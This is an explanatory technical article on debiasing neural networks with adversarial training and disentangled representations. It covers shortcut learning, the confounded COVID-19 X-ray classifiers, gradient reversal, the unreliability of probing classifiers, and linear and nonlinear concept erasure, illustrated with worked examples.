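# Adversarial training with disentangled representations against spurious correlations and dataset bias

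## How biased data collection teaches a model the wrong cue

Adversarial training with disentangled representations is a family of methods for training neural networks on data collected in a biased way. A network learns to predict a *target label*, such as the digit in an image, the disease in an X-ray or the quality of an answer, from examples in which some other factor often accompanies the label. This factor is the *bias attribute*, which papers in different fields also call a confounder, a nuisance, a spurious attribute or a sensitive attribute. A link between the bias attribute and the label that holds in the training data but may not hold elsewhere is a *spurious correlation*, and a prediction rule that relies on it is a *shortcut*. A network that has learned a shortcut scores well until someone uses it on data where the correlation is weaker, absent or reversed.

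The methods combine disentangling with an adversarial objective. Disentangling separates the bias attribute from the other information that the network extracts from its input. The adversarial objective, in which one part of the training procedure works against another, then removes the bias attribute, varies it or makes it useless for prediction. Both depart from *standard training*, called empirical risk minimisation (ERM), which minimises the average error on the training data. In *Achieving Robustness in the Wild via Adversarial Mixing with Disentangled Representations*, Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2019) point out that ERM has a guarantee only if the data in training and in use are drawn independently from the same distribution, and that biased collection often breaks this condition.

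### Selection bias in a set of photographs

*Latent Adversarial Debiasing* (Darlow, Jastrzębski and Storkey, 2020) illustrates the problem with photographs of cats and dogs. People photograph their dogs on walks, for instance in a field, and their cats at home on the sofa. Both animals spend time in both places, but the photographs do not show this.

Suppose there are 250 dogs and 250 cats indoors and the same numbers outdoors, and people photograph 90% of the outdoor dogs and indoor cats but only 10% of the indoor dogs and outdoor cats.

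| Animal and setting | Animals | Share photographed | Photographs | Rule "outdoors means dog" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog outdoors | 250 | 90% | 225 | right |
| Cat indoors | 250 | 90% | 225 | right |
| Dog indoors | 250 | 10% | 25 | wrong |
| Cat outdoors | 250 | 10% | 25 | wrong |

A rule that uses only the background is right on 450 of the 500 photographs, or 90%. Over the whole population it is right on 500 of 1,000 animals, no better than a coin toss. *Mutual information*, the number of bits that one variable provides about another, also differs between the photographs and the population. The background provides 0 bits about the animal in the population and about 0.53 bits in the photographs, out of the 1 bit needed to tell a cat from a dog with certainty.

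The correlation comes entirely from the decision to take a picture. Darlow and colleagues represent that decision by a variable *s*, which equals 1 if an example enters the dataset. Both the animal and the setting affect *s*, so each has an arrow into it in a causal diagram. Statisticians call such a variable a collider. Looking only at examples with *s* = 1 makes the animal and the setting correlated, even though they were independent before. This form of selection bias is therefore called *collider bias*.

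Spurious correlations can also have causes other than biased data collection. Cows do stand on grass most of the time, and Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, cite image classifiers that fail on a cow at the beach. In medical imaging, a third factor may influence both the label and the bias attribute, as *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (Müller and Berens, 2026) shows. The table of counts can look the same in all these cases, but they differ in how long the correlation will last. Using the correlation may even help on noisy data, as Funke and Vicol (2021) observe in *Disentanglement and Generalization Under Correlation Shifts*, but the gain disappears if the correlation changes.

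In the photographs, outdoor dogs and indoor cats are *bias-aligned* examples, because the background is the usual one for the label. Indoor dogs and outdoor cats are *bias-conflicting*. The *bias ratio*, the share of training examples that are bias-aligned, is 90%. *Rebalancing* means resampling or reweighting the examples until label and bias attribute no longer correlate. Here, using each bias-conflicting photograph nine times would increase each group of 25 to 225, matching the bias-aligned groups. A *correlation shift* is a change between training and test in the strength or direction of the correlation. For example, if the proportions were reversed in the next 500 photographs, the background rule would be right on only 50 of them.

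### Why networks take the easy cue

Because of how networks learn, they often pick up the background rule even though it has a higher training error than a rule that recognises the animal. The background rule is correct on 450 of the 500 photographs, while the animal rule is correct on all of them.

Training proceeds in small steps. At each step the procedure computes the gradient of the loss, meaning how the error would respond to small changes, and adjusts the network accordingly. Darlow and colleagues followed these gradients in an experiment that they call the one-pixel problem. They took MNIST, a standard collection of small images of handwritten digits, and wrote the answer into the top row of every training image: for class *k*, they set the *k*-th pixel to a fixed value. A network could now identify the digit from its shape or from the position of that pixel. They measured

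GR = ‖∂L/∂z₊‖ / ‖∂L/∂z₋‖,

where L is the training loss, z₋ stands for the pixels that encode the class and z₊ for the rest of the image. A value above 1 means that the loss is more sensitive to the drawn digit. At the start of training the value was above 1. After 230 of the 1,000 training steps the pixels carrying the code had come to dominate, and accuracy on test images was no better than chance.

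Darlow and colleagues conclude that networks tend to rely on easily computed signals and that this tendency operates through the gradients. Their experiment demonstrates this cleanly, but it is an extreme case because the pixel indicated the correct label in every training example (a bias ratio of 100%). A network could therefore ignore the digit without being penalised in training.

*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two properties of a feature that the one-pixel problem combines. *Predictivity* is how reliably the feature indicates the label, and *availability* is how easily a network can extract it from the input. Both affect which features the network uses. An experiment by Shah and colleagues, described in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026), held predictivity equal. Each example joined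 two images, either a handwritten 0 with a car or a handwritten 1 with a truck, so either image was enough to determine the label. The trained networks used only the digit, and their predictions didn't change when the vehicle was replaced with something else.

LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, study a case where the easy cue is the less reliable of the two, as the background is, and which is simple enough for proof. Each input is a list of *d* values, all +1 or −1. The label depends on whether the first two values differ, so neither value alone reveals it. The third value equals the label except in a small share λ of examples, the bias-conflicting ones. The learner is a two-layer network trained by the usual method, stochastic gradient descent (SGD).

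The weight on the third value grows exponentially at first. The network soon classifies the bias-aligned examples by a wide margin, so its loss on them becomes small and learning slows while the true signal is still weak. If λ shrinks faster than 1/log *d* as *d* grows, accuracy approaches 100% on bias-aligned examples and 0% on bias-conflicting ones. This happens even with about as much data as would be enough to learn the true rule if the shortcut were absent.

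That theorem does not cover a bias ratio fixed at 90%. LaBonte and Muthukumar simulated a run with λ = 0.1 and *d* = 100, and the shortcut also dominated there while the signal stayed suppressed. For fixed λ, they also report preliminary evidence that the network eventually learns the true rule in a separate group of neurons, without losing the shortcut. If that holds more widely, a biased network may already contain the information it needs, and a remedy has to change which information the final prediction uses.

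Training may partly correct itself. According to *When Data Imbalance Helps* (2026), once a network has learned the shortcut, the bias-aligned examples contribute little to the gradient and the few conflicting ones gain relative weight, enough in capable models to overcome the preference for the simple cue. The photographs show how this could work. Under the usual logistic loss, the size of each example's gradient with respect to the network's output is one minus the probability given to the correct label. At the start that probability is about 0.5, so the gradient sizes add up to about 225 for the aligned photographs and 25 for the conflicting ones. When the network gives a probability of 0.9 to whatever label the background suggests, both totals are 45.

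The quantity of data also affects which cue a model learns. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Kasetty, Nishikawa-Toomey and Sridhar, 2026) treats learning as compression, where the best rule minimises the length of its own description plus the length of the extra information needed to recover the labels. With the background rule, recovering the labels of the 500 photographs still takes roughly 235 bits. Recognising the animal saves those bits, but gives a shorter total only if the more complex rule takes fewer than 235 extra bits to describe. With 500,000 photographs the saving is a thousand times larger, so more data of the same kind can make a model abandon a shortcut. Kasetty and colleagues also find a regime in which less data helps, because it keeps a network from learning complex but unreliable cues.

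None of this helps at a bias ratio of 100%, because there are no conflicting examples to gain weight. The more complex rule then has no advantage, however large the dataset becomes. Something other than the data has to supply the assumption that the animal matters and the background does not.

### COVID-19 and the chest X-ray

In the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers published many networks that appeared to detect the disease in chest X-rays with high accuracy. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt the kind of dataset behind these results. The positive images, 408 radiographs from 262 patients, came from a public collection gathered from figures in scientific publications and from websites. The negative images, 112,120 radiographs from 30,805 patients, came from one American hospital, the National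 Institutes of Health Clinical Center.

Every positive came from one source and every negative from the other, so any systematic difference between the sources, such as equipment, cropping or how patients stood, perfectly predicted the disease. DeGrave and colleagues call this near *worst-case confounding*. The Allen School (2021), the University of Washington computer science school where they worked, attributes the risk to how little training data existed for such a new disease.

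They trained a standard image network on this dataset. It performed very well on held-out radiographs from the same sources, but lost half of its predictive performance on radiographs from hospitals in the Valencia region of Spain. They measured performance by the *area under the ROC curve* (AUC or AUROC), which is the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

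To find out what the network was using, DeGrave and colleagues drew saliency maps, which score each pixel by its influence on the output. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs. They also frequently highlighted laterality markers (letters or tokens that mark the patient's left or right side), arrows found only in the collection of published figures, the edges of the image and the position of the shoulders.

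A highlighted region is only a hint, so they edited the images directly. Swapping the laterality markers between one positive and one negative image raised the negative image's predicted log odds of COVID-19 by 13.85, multiplying the odds by about a million, and lowered the positive image's log odds by 5.63. None of 1,000 random patches of the same size swapped into the positive image lowered the prediction as much. Moving the shoulders of a negative image to the top corners, where they tended to be in the positive images, raised the log odds by 6.57. These effects come from individual images and may not be typical in size, but they show that the markers and the position of the shoulders changed the predictions.

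The evidence did not support other explanations for the drop. Simpler models, which might have been less prone to confounding, generalised no better. The published figures might have shown more obvious disease than ordinary hospital cases, but the gap remained when DeGrave and colleagues relabelled the Spanish data to count as positive only images in which a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19.

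More careful collection did not remove the problem either. Their second dataset took both classes from the Valencia region, but the 1,596 positive images came from several hospitals and the 96,270 negative ones came from a single hospital over a different period. Networks trained on it also did well on internal tests and poorly on the other dataset. A later paper, *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, is somewhat more encouraging about curation. It used classifiers that were each built to respond to one specific shortcut, and found differences in sharpness and contrast between the classes of COVIDx, an open dataset compiled by computer scientists, but not in three datasets curated by medical professionals. Those three datasets may still contain other shortcuts.

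### Reshuffled test sets and new sources

The usual test set, called *i.i.d.* (independent and identically distributed), is a random portion of the collected data, so it has the same biases. Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to distinguish stars from moons. In the training images, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new images with the same pattern, but its accuracy fell to chance when the positions changed, because it had learned location instead of shape. An i.i.d. test could not have revealed this, since location and shape both predict the correct label when the pattern holds.

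A test set can distinguish them only if it comes from a different distribution than the training data (*out-of-distribution*, or o.o.d.). One way to get such a test set is to *reshuffle* data from the same source as the training data, resampling the examples to change the correlation. Müller and Berens, for example, subsample a balanced test set, in which label and bias attribute are uncorrelated, and an inverted one, in which 95% of the examples have the combinations that were rare in training. The other way is to use data from a *new source*, such as another hospital, camera or group of people.

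Reshuffling isolates one known attribute and keeps everything else fixed, so it precisely measures a model's reliance on that attribute. It cannot reveal a shortcut that no one has thought to label. A balanced set of the pet photographs would reveal the network's reliance on the background, but not whether it also depends on the cameras that owners use. Pictures from an animal shelter might reveal that dependence.

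Data from a new source may contain the same shortcut. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise the direction of the X-ray beam and the patient's sex in both internal and external data, and that the difference in patient positioning appeared in both of their datasets. Some of the performance that remained on the Spanish data could therefore still have come from shortcuts. They estimate that only a minority of the networks' total performance reflected signs of disease.

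### Representations, and the two meanings of "adversarial"

An *encoder* is a network, or part of one, that turns an input such as an image into a list of numbers called the *latent representation*. Another component, often a simple classifier, makes the prediction from that list. In an ordinary network, the animal, background and lighting may all affect each number. A *disentangled representation* keeps different factors in separate parts, each called a *subspace*. Müller and Berens use four numbers per image, two for the target label and two for the bias attribute. Some methods add a *decoder*, which turns a latent representation back into an image, so one can change the background numbers and see the same dog indoors.

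Requiring the subspaces to have no mutual information fails when the attributes themselves correlate, as Funke and Vicol note. If the pet photographs were split perfectly, with the animal in one subspace and the background in the other, the subspaces would still share 0.53 bits, and forcing that figure to zero would damage one of them. A weaker requirement is that they have no *conditional mutual information*, the information two variables still share once a third is known. The subspaces then need to be independent only among examples with the same attribute value. To test separately whether a representation is clean, one trains a fresh classifier to predict the bias attribute from the part that should not contain it. Any information about the attribute that the classifier can still recover is called *leakage*.

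The word "adversarial" has two meanings in this literature. In one, the *adversary* is a second network trained against the encoder. It receives the latent representation and tries to predict the bias attribute, or to detect dependence between subspaces; the encoder learns to defeat it while still supporting the prediction of the target label. In the version that Müller and Berens describe, the encoder minimises

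(loss on the target label) − β × (loss on the bias attribute),

where β sets the strength of the pressure, and the adversary minimises its own loss on the bias attribute. The images stay as they are and the representation changes.

In the other meaning, which is *worst-case training*, the adversary is a search. For each training example the procedure looks for the permitted alteration on which the model does worst, and trains the model on the result. Gowal and colleagues write the aim as

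minimise over f the average of max over t of L(f(t(x)), y),

where f is the model, x the input, y its label and t any alteration that should leave the label unchanged. Everything depends on which alterations count. The older work allowed tiny changes to pixels, and such training does little against shortcuts of the kind described here: adversarial training was among the remedies that Shah and colleagues tried on the paired digits and vehicles, and the networks went on ignoring the vehicle. With a disentangled representation the search can range over larger changes, such as a digit's colour or a person's make-up. Darlow and colleagues also search in a latent representation, but for the change that leaves a shortcut classifier least certain.

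In data like the COVID-19 collection, an adversary that removes the bias attribute can also remove the information needed to detect the disease. When every positive image comes from one source and every negative image from another, a representation that contains no information about the source also contains none about the disease. For this reason, DeGrave and colleagues rule out unsupervised domain adaptation for that collection. This popular group of methods makes a representation uninformative about where an image came from.

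## Removing a labelled attribute with an adversary

The most direct way to use an adversary requires labels for both the target and the bias attribute. For the pet photographs, someone would have to record whether each animal was indoors or outdoors. The encoder then trains together with two networks that take its latent representation as input, a task classifier that predicts the animal and an adversary that predicts the background. The encoder and the task classifier minimise the task loss minus λ times the adversary's loss, where λ is the weight that Müller and Berens call β. At λ = 0 this is standard training. A larger λ trains the encoder more strongly to make the background hard to predict, even if accuracy on the animal falls.

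### One training step

The encoder has to change in the direction that raises the adversary's loss, whereas ordinary training software only lowers losses. Ganin and Lempitsky (2014), in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation*, solved this with a *gradient reversal layer* between the encoder and the adversary. When the network makes a prediction, the layer passes the latent representation on unchanged. When the software works backwards to compute how each weight should change, the layer multiplies the adversary's gradient by −λ before it reaches the encoder. With step size μ, one step changes the weights θ as follows:

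- encoder: θ_E ← θ_E − μ (∂L_task/∂θ_E − λ ∂L_adv/∂θ_E)
- task classifier: θ_T ← θ_T − μ ∂L_task/∂θ_T
- adversary: θ_A ← θ_A − μ ∂L_adv/∂θ_A

Suppose the latent representation of an image of a dog outdoors has two numbers, one for the animal and one for the background, and both equal 1. The task classifier adds the two numbers, and the adversary doubles the background number. Both get 2, which the logistic function converts to a probability of 0.88 for the correct answer.

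The gradient of the task loss is (−0.12, −0.12), so raising either number would lower the loss. The adversary's gradient is (0, −0.24), because the adversary uses only the background number. With λ = 1, the reversal layer turns this into (0, 0.24), and adding the task gradient gives the encoder (−0.12, 0.12). Descent moves against the gradient, so the encoder's weights change to raise the animal number and lower the background number. Without the adversary, both would have risen. In the same step, the adversary increases its weights on both numbers, which makes it better at detecting the background that remains.

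Ganin and Lempitsky designed this method to move a classifier from one collection of images to another, such as from synthetic images to real ones. The attribute to remove was the collection an image came from, and only the original collection had target labels. They justified the method with a bound from learning theory. A classifier's error on the new collection is at most its error on the original one, plus half a measure of how different the two collections are in the representation, plus a constant. The adversary's loss indicates this difference only if the adversary is close to the best possible one.

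In *Censoring Representations with an Adversary*, Edwards and Storkey (2015) made early use of the same idea for fairness and privacy. They hid gender while predicting from census records whether a person earned over $50,000, and hid race while predicting from hospital records whether a patient would be readmitted. They also removed surnames written across pictures of faces. They considered it unrealistic to train the adversary to its optimum at every step, so they alternated between updating the adversary and updating the other networks.

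Edwards and Storkey had to keep the adversary and the encoder balanced. If the adversary is too good, the encoder receives only weak gradients, and if it is too poor, the gradients carry no useful information. They tried pausing the adversary when its accuracy was above, for example, 90%, and pausing the encoder when that accuracy was below 60%, which sometimes helped. They reported statistically significant improvements over earlier fairness methods in most comparisons. A poor adversary also makes removal hard to verify, because its accuracy is low whether or not the encoder has removed the attribute.

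### Demographic attributes that survive in text

Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, tested whether an attribute is gone when the adversary fails to predict it during training. They used two tasks on Twitter messages: predicting whether a message had originally contained positive or negative emojis (sentiment), and predicting whether it had addressed another user (mention). The attributes to hide were the writer's race, gender and age. The race labels were predicted from location and wording, so they really separate African-American English from Standard American English.

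Each dataset had at least 160,000 training messages and 10,000 for evaluation. Elazar and Goldberg balanced them so that the task label and the attribute were uncorrelated and a random guess at either would be right half the time. The encoder was a small recurrent network, which processes a message word by word, and the adversary had one hidden layer. After training, they froze the encoder and trained a new classifier, the *attacker*, to predict the attribute from the encoder's output. The attacker had the same architecture as the adversary and used the same messages.

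In every setting, the adversary's accuracy ended near 50% and the attacker did better. On the sentiment task with race as the attribute, for example, the adversary's accuracy after 50 passes through the data was 49.0%, which is about chance, while the attacker's was 56.0%.

| Task and attribute | Attacker, no adversary in training | Attacker, adversary in training | Task accuracy, no adversary | Task accuracy, with adversary |
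|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, race | 64.5 | 56.0 | 67.4 | 64.7 |
| Mention, race | 71.5 | 63.1 | 81.2 | 81.5 |
| Mention, gender | 60.1 | 58.5 | 77.5 | 75.6 |
| Mention, age | 59.4 | 57.3 | 74.7 | 72.5 |

The adversary removed more than half of the attacker's advantage over chance on the sentiment task, but only about a sixth for gender.

One possible explanation is overfitting, in which the encoder hides the attribute only in the messages it trained on. Elazar and Goldberg ruled this out by training attackers on 90% of the training messages and testing them on the other 10%, where their accuracy was still between 58.1% and 64.3%. On 166,000 new messages from the same corpus, the attacker for race did slightly better than before, at 59.7%. A more likely explanation is that the encoder only has to defeat the adversary in its current state, and both keep changing, whereas an attacker trains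 against a fixed encoder.

They then strengthened the adversary in several ways. Widening its hidden layer from 300 units to as many as 8,000 helped with gender, where the attacker's accuracy fell to 55.4%, but no wider adversary improved on the original for race on the sentiment task. Raising λ helped in some settings, but at λ = 5 the sentiment classifier never did better than chance. The most consistent gains came from training against five adversaries with different starting weights. This lowered the attacker's accuracy to 54.8% for race, 54.1% for gender and 55.7% for age, while task accuracy fell by another one to two and a half points. With ten adversaries, the task classifier could not learn.

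These balanced datasets are easier than the biased collections that debiasing is meant for. Elazar and Goldberg therefore also built unbalanced ones, in which one group wrote, for example, 80% of the positive messages and 20% of the negative ones. They kept the attacker's data balanced so that the attacker could not score well by detecting sentiment. The attacker's accuracy in predicting race was 73.5% without an adversary, 60.6% with the standard one and between 63.8% and 69.4% with wider ones. Five adversaries lowered it to 58.6%, but sentiment accuracy fell from 79.5% without an adversary to 71.5%.

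### Probes that use the wrong features

Strengthening the adversary helps only if a classifier trained to predict the attribute relies on the features that the attribute produces. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, prove that it may rely on others. Their result covers any *probing classifier*, or probe, meaning a classifier that predicts an attribute from a representation, and they chose conditions that should favour a correct probe:

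- The encoder is fixed and its representation is already disentangled, with the attribute's features in one block of coordinates and the task features in another.
- A linear rule on the attribute's block alone predicts the attribute perfectly.
- Among the examples closest to that rule's decision boundary, the task features also predict the attribute. This is how the proof expresses spurious correlation.
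- Training finds the linear rule with the largest *margin*, the distance from the boundary to the nearest example. Logistic loss leads to the same rule on separable data if training runs long enough.

Under these assumptions the probe always gives some weight to the task features, although they add nothing to its accuracy. Made-up values for the 500 pet photographs show why.

| Photograph | Number | Animal feature | Background feature | Sum |
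|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outdoor dog | 225 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Indoor cat | 225 | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| Outdoor cat | 25 | −1 | 3 | 2 |
| Indoor dog | 25 | 1 | −3 | −2 |

A probe for the background could use the background feature alone and be right every time, with a margin of 1. It would also be right every time using the sum of the two features, but with a larger margin of √2, or about 1.41, so the trained probe uses the sum.

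*Iterative nullspace projection* (INLP), a popular removal method, trains a linear probe, deletes the direction the probe uses, and repeats. In the first round, it deletes the sum of the two features and leaves only their difference, which is 0 for all outdoor dogs and all indoor cats, so 450 of the 500 photographs become indistinguishable. The difference still indicates the background in the other 50, so a second round deletes it too, leaving nothing. Kumar and colleagues prove that INLP can damage the task features in its first step, that later steps cannot repair the damage, and that enough steps can destroy the whole representation.

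For adversarial removal, they add a trainable linear layer after the fixed encoder, followed by a linear task classifier and a linear adversary. The ideal layer removes the attribute completely. They show that another layer exists that keeps some of the attribute's features, but holds the adversary to the same accuracy and gives the task classifier a larger margin than the ideal layer does. If the label and the attribute also correlate among the examples nearest the boundary, and the attribute's features help the task enough there, this flawed layer also scores better on the combined objective, so training selects it over the ideal one.

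Real encoders are neither fixed nor perfectly disentangled, so Kumar and colleagues also ran experiments without these assumptions, mostly with the language model RoBERTa. They started from "clean" task classifiers, trained only on examples with a single value of the attribute so that there was no correlation to learn. A sound removal method should leave such a classifier unchanged. On MultiNLI, where the task is to decide whether one sentence contradicts another and the attribute is the presence of negation words, INLP reduced the clean classifier to guessing at every correlation above zero that they tried. Stopping early did not solve the problem. In a synthetic task with sentence length as the attribute, stopping when accuracy first dropped left a classifier whose predicted probabilities changed by about 25 percentage points when the length changed.

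To measure reliance on the attribute, they compare accuracy on bias-conflicting examples with that of a clean classifier:

ψ = |1 − (accuracy of the model) / (accuracy of a clean model)|.

If a clean model scores 80% on these examples and the debiased one 60%, ψ is 0.25. On MultiNLI, adversarial training lowered ψ relative to standard training but left it well above zero. On two Twitter datasets it made no significant difference. Adversarial training also made a clean MultiNLI classifier start to use negation.

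These experiments also make leakage figures harder to interpret. If 90% of examples are bias-aligned, a probe can predict the background with 90% accuracy from a representation that contains only the animal. Kumar and colleagues' adversarially trained probes settled at about this accuracy, which is consistent with either complete removal or none. Elazar and Goldberg avoided this ambiguity by giving their attacker balanced data, so their figures reflect information beyond the task label.

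### Less biased predictions from representations that still leak

A controlled benchmark lets researchers compare leakage with bias in the predictions. Reddy, Sharma and colleagues trained about 3,000 models for *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Algorithms in Representation Learning through Fairness Metrics* (NeurIPS 2021). In their main image dataset, the task was to tell even digits from odd ones, and the bias attribute was a blue or red background. In one setting, 10% of the even digits and 90% of the odd ones had a blue background, a bias ratio of 90%. The test set came from the same source but was reshuffled so that all four combinations of digit type and background colour were equally common.

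The experiments measured bias by *equalised odds*. Among digits of the same class, this compares how often the model answers "even" on blue and on red backgrounds, and a score of 1 means no difference. Leakage was measured by training a fresh classifier to predict the background from the representation. Laftr, one of the tested methods, trains an encoder against an adversary, which in the version shown here also receives the target label. Cfair uses a separate adversary for each class. Ffvae splits the representation into a subspace for the attribute and a subspace for everything else, and its leakage was measured on the second subspace.

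| Model | Accuracy | Equalised odds | Background recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected network, standard training | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.96 |
| Convolutional network, standard training | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| Laftr | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.98 |
| Cfair | 0.82 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| Ffvae | 0.71 | 0.45 | 1.00 |

Laftr gave the most accurate and least biased predictions in this setting, yet the background could be predicted almost perfectly from its representation. Reddy and colleagues suspect that such methods succeed because their losses balance the groups, and that removing the attribute contributes little. The evidence for this is only suggestive, because they picked the best training settings separately for each column and the three figures in a row may therefore come from different networks.

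The pattern also depends on the data. On census records with age as the attribute, Laftr and Cfair usually leaked less than a standard network did, and a fresh classifier often predicted age little better than chance. Reddy and colleagues put this down to age being only one of 112 input features, while the background fills most of the image. Ffvae still leaked age almost completely. On the digits, at a bias ratio of 99%, Laftr's accuracy fell to 0.65 and its equalised odds to 0.31, still better than the convolutional network's 0.56 and 0.12.

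### When leakage matters

Elazar and Goldberg treated it as a failure if a fresh classifier could recover the attribute, but Kumar and colleagues object that the task classifier may ignore information that a fresh classifier can recover. If no classifier can recover the attribute, the task classifier's predictions cannot depend on it. Recovering the attribute shows only that the predictions could depend on it, not that they do. For a single classifier with a fixed purpose, accuracy on bias-conflicting examples is the more direct test of that dependence.

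However, the representation may later be used for other purposes. Edwards and Storkey wanted one party to remove the attribute from a representation so that others could use it with any classifier. Those later classifiers can use any information about the attribute that remains, and Reddy and colleagues warn that they may turn out biased even if the original one was not. If the aim is privacy, leaving that information in the representation is itself the harm.

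The information a task classifier can use also depends on the classifier's form. In most networks the last layer is linear, and *Removing Spurious Concepts from Neural Network Representations via Joint Subspace Estimation* (2023) cites a result that, with two classes, such a layer cannot use information about the attribute that only a nonlinear classifier could recover. This supports a more modest goal called *linear guardedness*, which is met when no linear classifier can predict the attribute better than a constant guess, as measured by the usual training losses. According to *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters, 2025), researchers turned to this more tractable goal after finding that adversaries did not remove attributes reliably.

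Linear guardedness holds exactly when every coordinate of the representation has zero covariance with the attribute. A projection computed directly from the data can achieve this without an adversary. In the made-up photographs, the animal feature has a covariance of 0.8 with the background (coded as 1 outdoors and −1 indoors), and the background feature has a covariance of 1.2. Removing the direction (0.8, 1.2) leaves one number, 3 × animal feature − 2 × background feature, which equals 1 for outdoor dogs, −1 for indoor cats, −9 for outdoor cats and 9 for indoor dogs.

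The feature's sign identifies every animal correctly, indoors and outdoors. Its average is 0 for both backgrounds, so a linear classifier trained in the usual way learns nothing about the background. This result depends on the bias ratio. In a set with equal numbers of all four kinds of photograph, the averages would be −4 outdoors and 4 indoors, and a linear classifier could detect the background. Even when the averages are both 0, a nonlinear classifier can recover the background without error, since each value belongs to only one kind of photograph. Among dogs alone, a linear classifier can do so too, because 1 always means outdoors and 9 always means indoors.

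### Erasure methods in 2025 and 2026

Linear methods differ in what they preserve. LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) changes the representation as little as possible. SPLICE, proposed by Holstege and colleagues, also keeps the covariance between the representation and the target label. They prove that keeping this covariance makes no difference if one refits the last layer without regularisation (a penalty on large weights), because all projections that remove the same directions then produce the same predictions. With regularisation, SPLICE had higher overall and worst-group accuracy than LEACE as label and attribute became more correlated in training, on reshuffled test sets of biographies and of toxic comments.

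The choice between LEACE and SPLICE also matters when the last layer stays unchanged, as it usually does in a language model. Holstege and colleagues used each method to edit Llama 3 8B, aiming to remove stereotypes about professions while keeping factual gender, such as the difference between "waiter" and "waitress". Before the edit, a one-unit rise in a profession's stereotype score multiplied the odds of "he" over "she" by 3.98. Both methods reduced this factor to below 1. The corresponding factor for factual gender fell from 19.02 to 7.68 with LEACE, but only to 13.43 with SPLICE.

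Nonlinear removal has proved harder. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) calls it largely an open problem and finds that gradient reversal does not fully remove the attribute. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) also reports that existing methods remain vulnerable to nonlinear classifiers. Its method removes the attribute gradually and tracks how much useful information is lost in the process. Representations from more capable models lose less, and the paper describes these representations as better disentangled.

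Some later results come close to full removal on particular datasets. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) hid gender while predicting profession on Bias in Bios, a set of short biographies. Three kinds of fresh classifier recovered gender with 54.3% to 56.8% accuracy, where always guessing the more common gender gives 53.7%. Profession accuracy stayed between 73.3% and 75.4%. On the mention task with tweets labelled by dialect, the best fresh classifier reached 57.3%. Elazar and Goldberg's attacker had reached 63.1% on the same kind of data, but the two figures are not strictly comparable because the encoders and data preparation may differ.

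Those figures for Bias in Bios pool all professions. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) instead trained a separate linear probe within each class of the target label. On the same biographies, most of the methods it compared still leaked heavily within classes, although they met their limit on overall linear leakage. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) also distinguishes global from task-conditional removal, and adds that a linear score can still be informative by AUC when the group averages are equal. In the example of the made-up photographs, the number that remained after linear removal ranks a random outdoor photograph above a random indoor one 81% of the time, an AUC of 0.81.

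## Separating attributes that are correlated in the training data

The adversaries described so far are mostly meant to remove the bias attribute from the representation altogether. When the attribute correlates with the target label, removing it completely conflicts with predicting the label accurately. In the pet photographs, even a representation of only the animal carries some information about the background. Funke and Vicol instead keep both attributes, each in its own subspace, and require the subspaces to be independent only among examples that share an attribute value.

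### What full independence costs

Take two attributes, s₁ and s₂, that each equal 0 or 1 equally often and agree in 95% of examples. Identifying s₁ takes 1 bit. Someone who already knows s₂ still lacks

H(s₁ | s₂) = −0.95 log₂ 0.95 − 0.05 log₂ 0.05 ≈ 0.286 bits,

so the two attributes share the other 0.714 bits. Now let z be any representation that is independent of s₂. The chain rule for mutual information gives

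I(z; s₁) ≤ I(z; s₁, s₂) = I(z; s₂) + I(z; s₁ | s₂) = I(z; s₁ | s₂) ≤ 0.286.

The representation can therefore carry at most 0.286 bits of the 1 bit needed for s₁. In the pet photographs, where the agreement is 90%, the limit is 0.47 bits.

A classifier that predicts s₁ from z can be right at most 55% of the time. Its prediction must equal 1 at the same rate r whether s₂ is 0 or 1. Among examples with s₂ = 1, s₁ equals 1 in 95% of cases, so the error rate is at least |0.95 − r|. Among examples with s₂ = 0, s₁ equals 1 in 5% of cases, so the error rate is at least |r − 0.05|. The two error rates add up to at least 0.9 for any r, so they average at least 45%. *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (2019) gives the general rule for two groups of people: at least one group has an error rate of at least half the difference between the groups' label frequencies.

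A related lower bound comes from Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*. It covers methods that make two collections of data look alike in the representation, as Ganin and Lempitsky's does:

ε₁ + ε₂ ≥ ½ (d_Y − d_Z)².

Here ε₁ and ε₂ are the error rates on the two collections, d_Y is the distance between their label distributions, and d_Z is the distance between their distributions in the representation. Both are Jensen–Shannon distances, which run from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that do not overlap. The bound applies when d_Y is at least as large as d_Z.

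In the example, the bound's two collections are the data points with s₂ = 0 and those with s₂ = 1. Then d_Y² equals the mutual information, 0.714, and if d_Z = 0 the two error rates must sum to at least 0.357. This is well below the 0.9 derived directly, and Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their bound is not always tight. The bound has the advantage of also covering partial removal, because the minimum error grows as d_Z shrinks. *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* (2019) proves a similar trade-off for groups of people. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) concludes that learning an invariant representation while minimising error on the original collection is "fundamentally flawed" when the label distributions differ.

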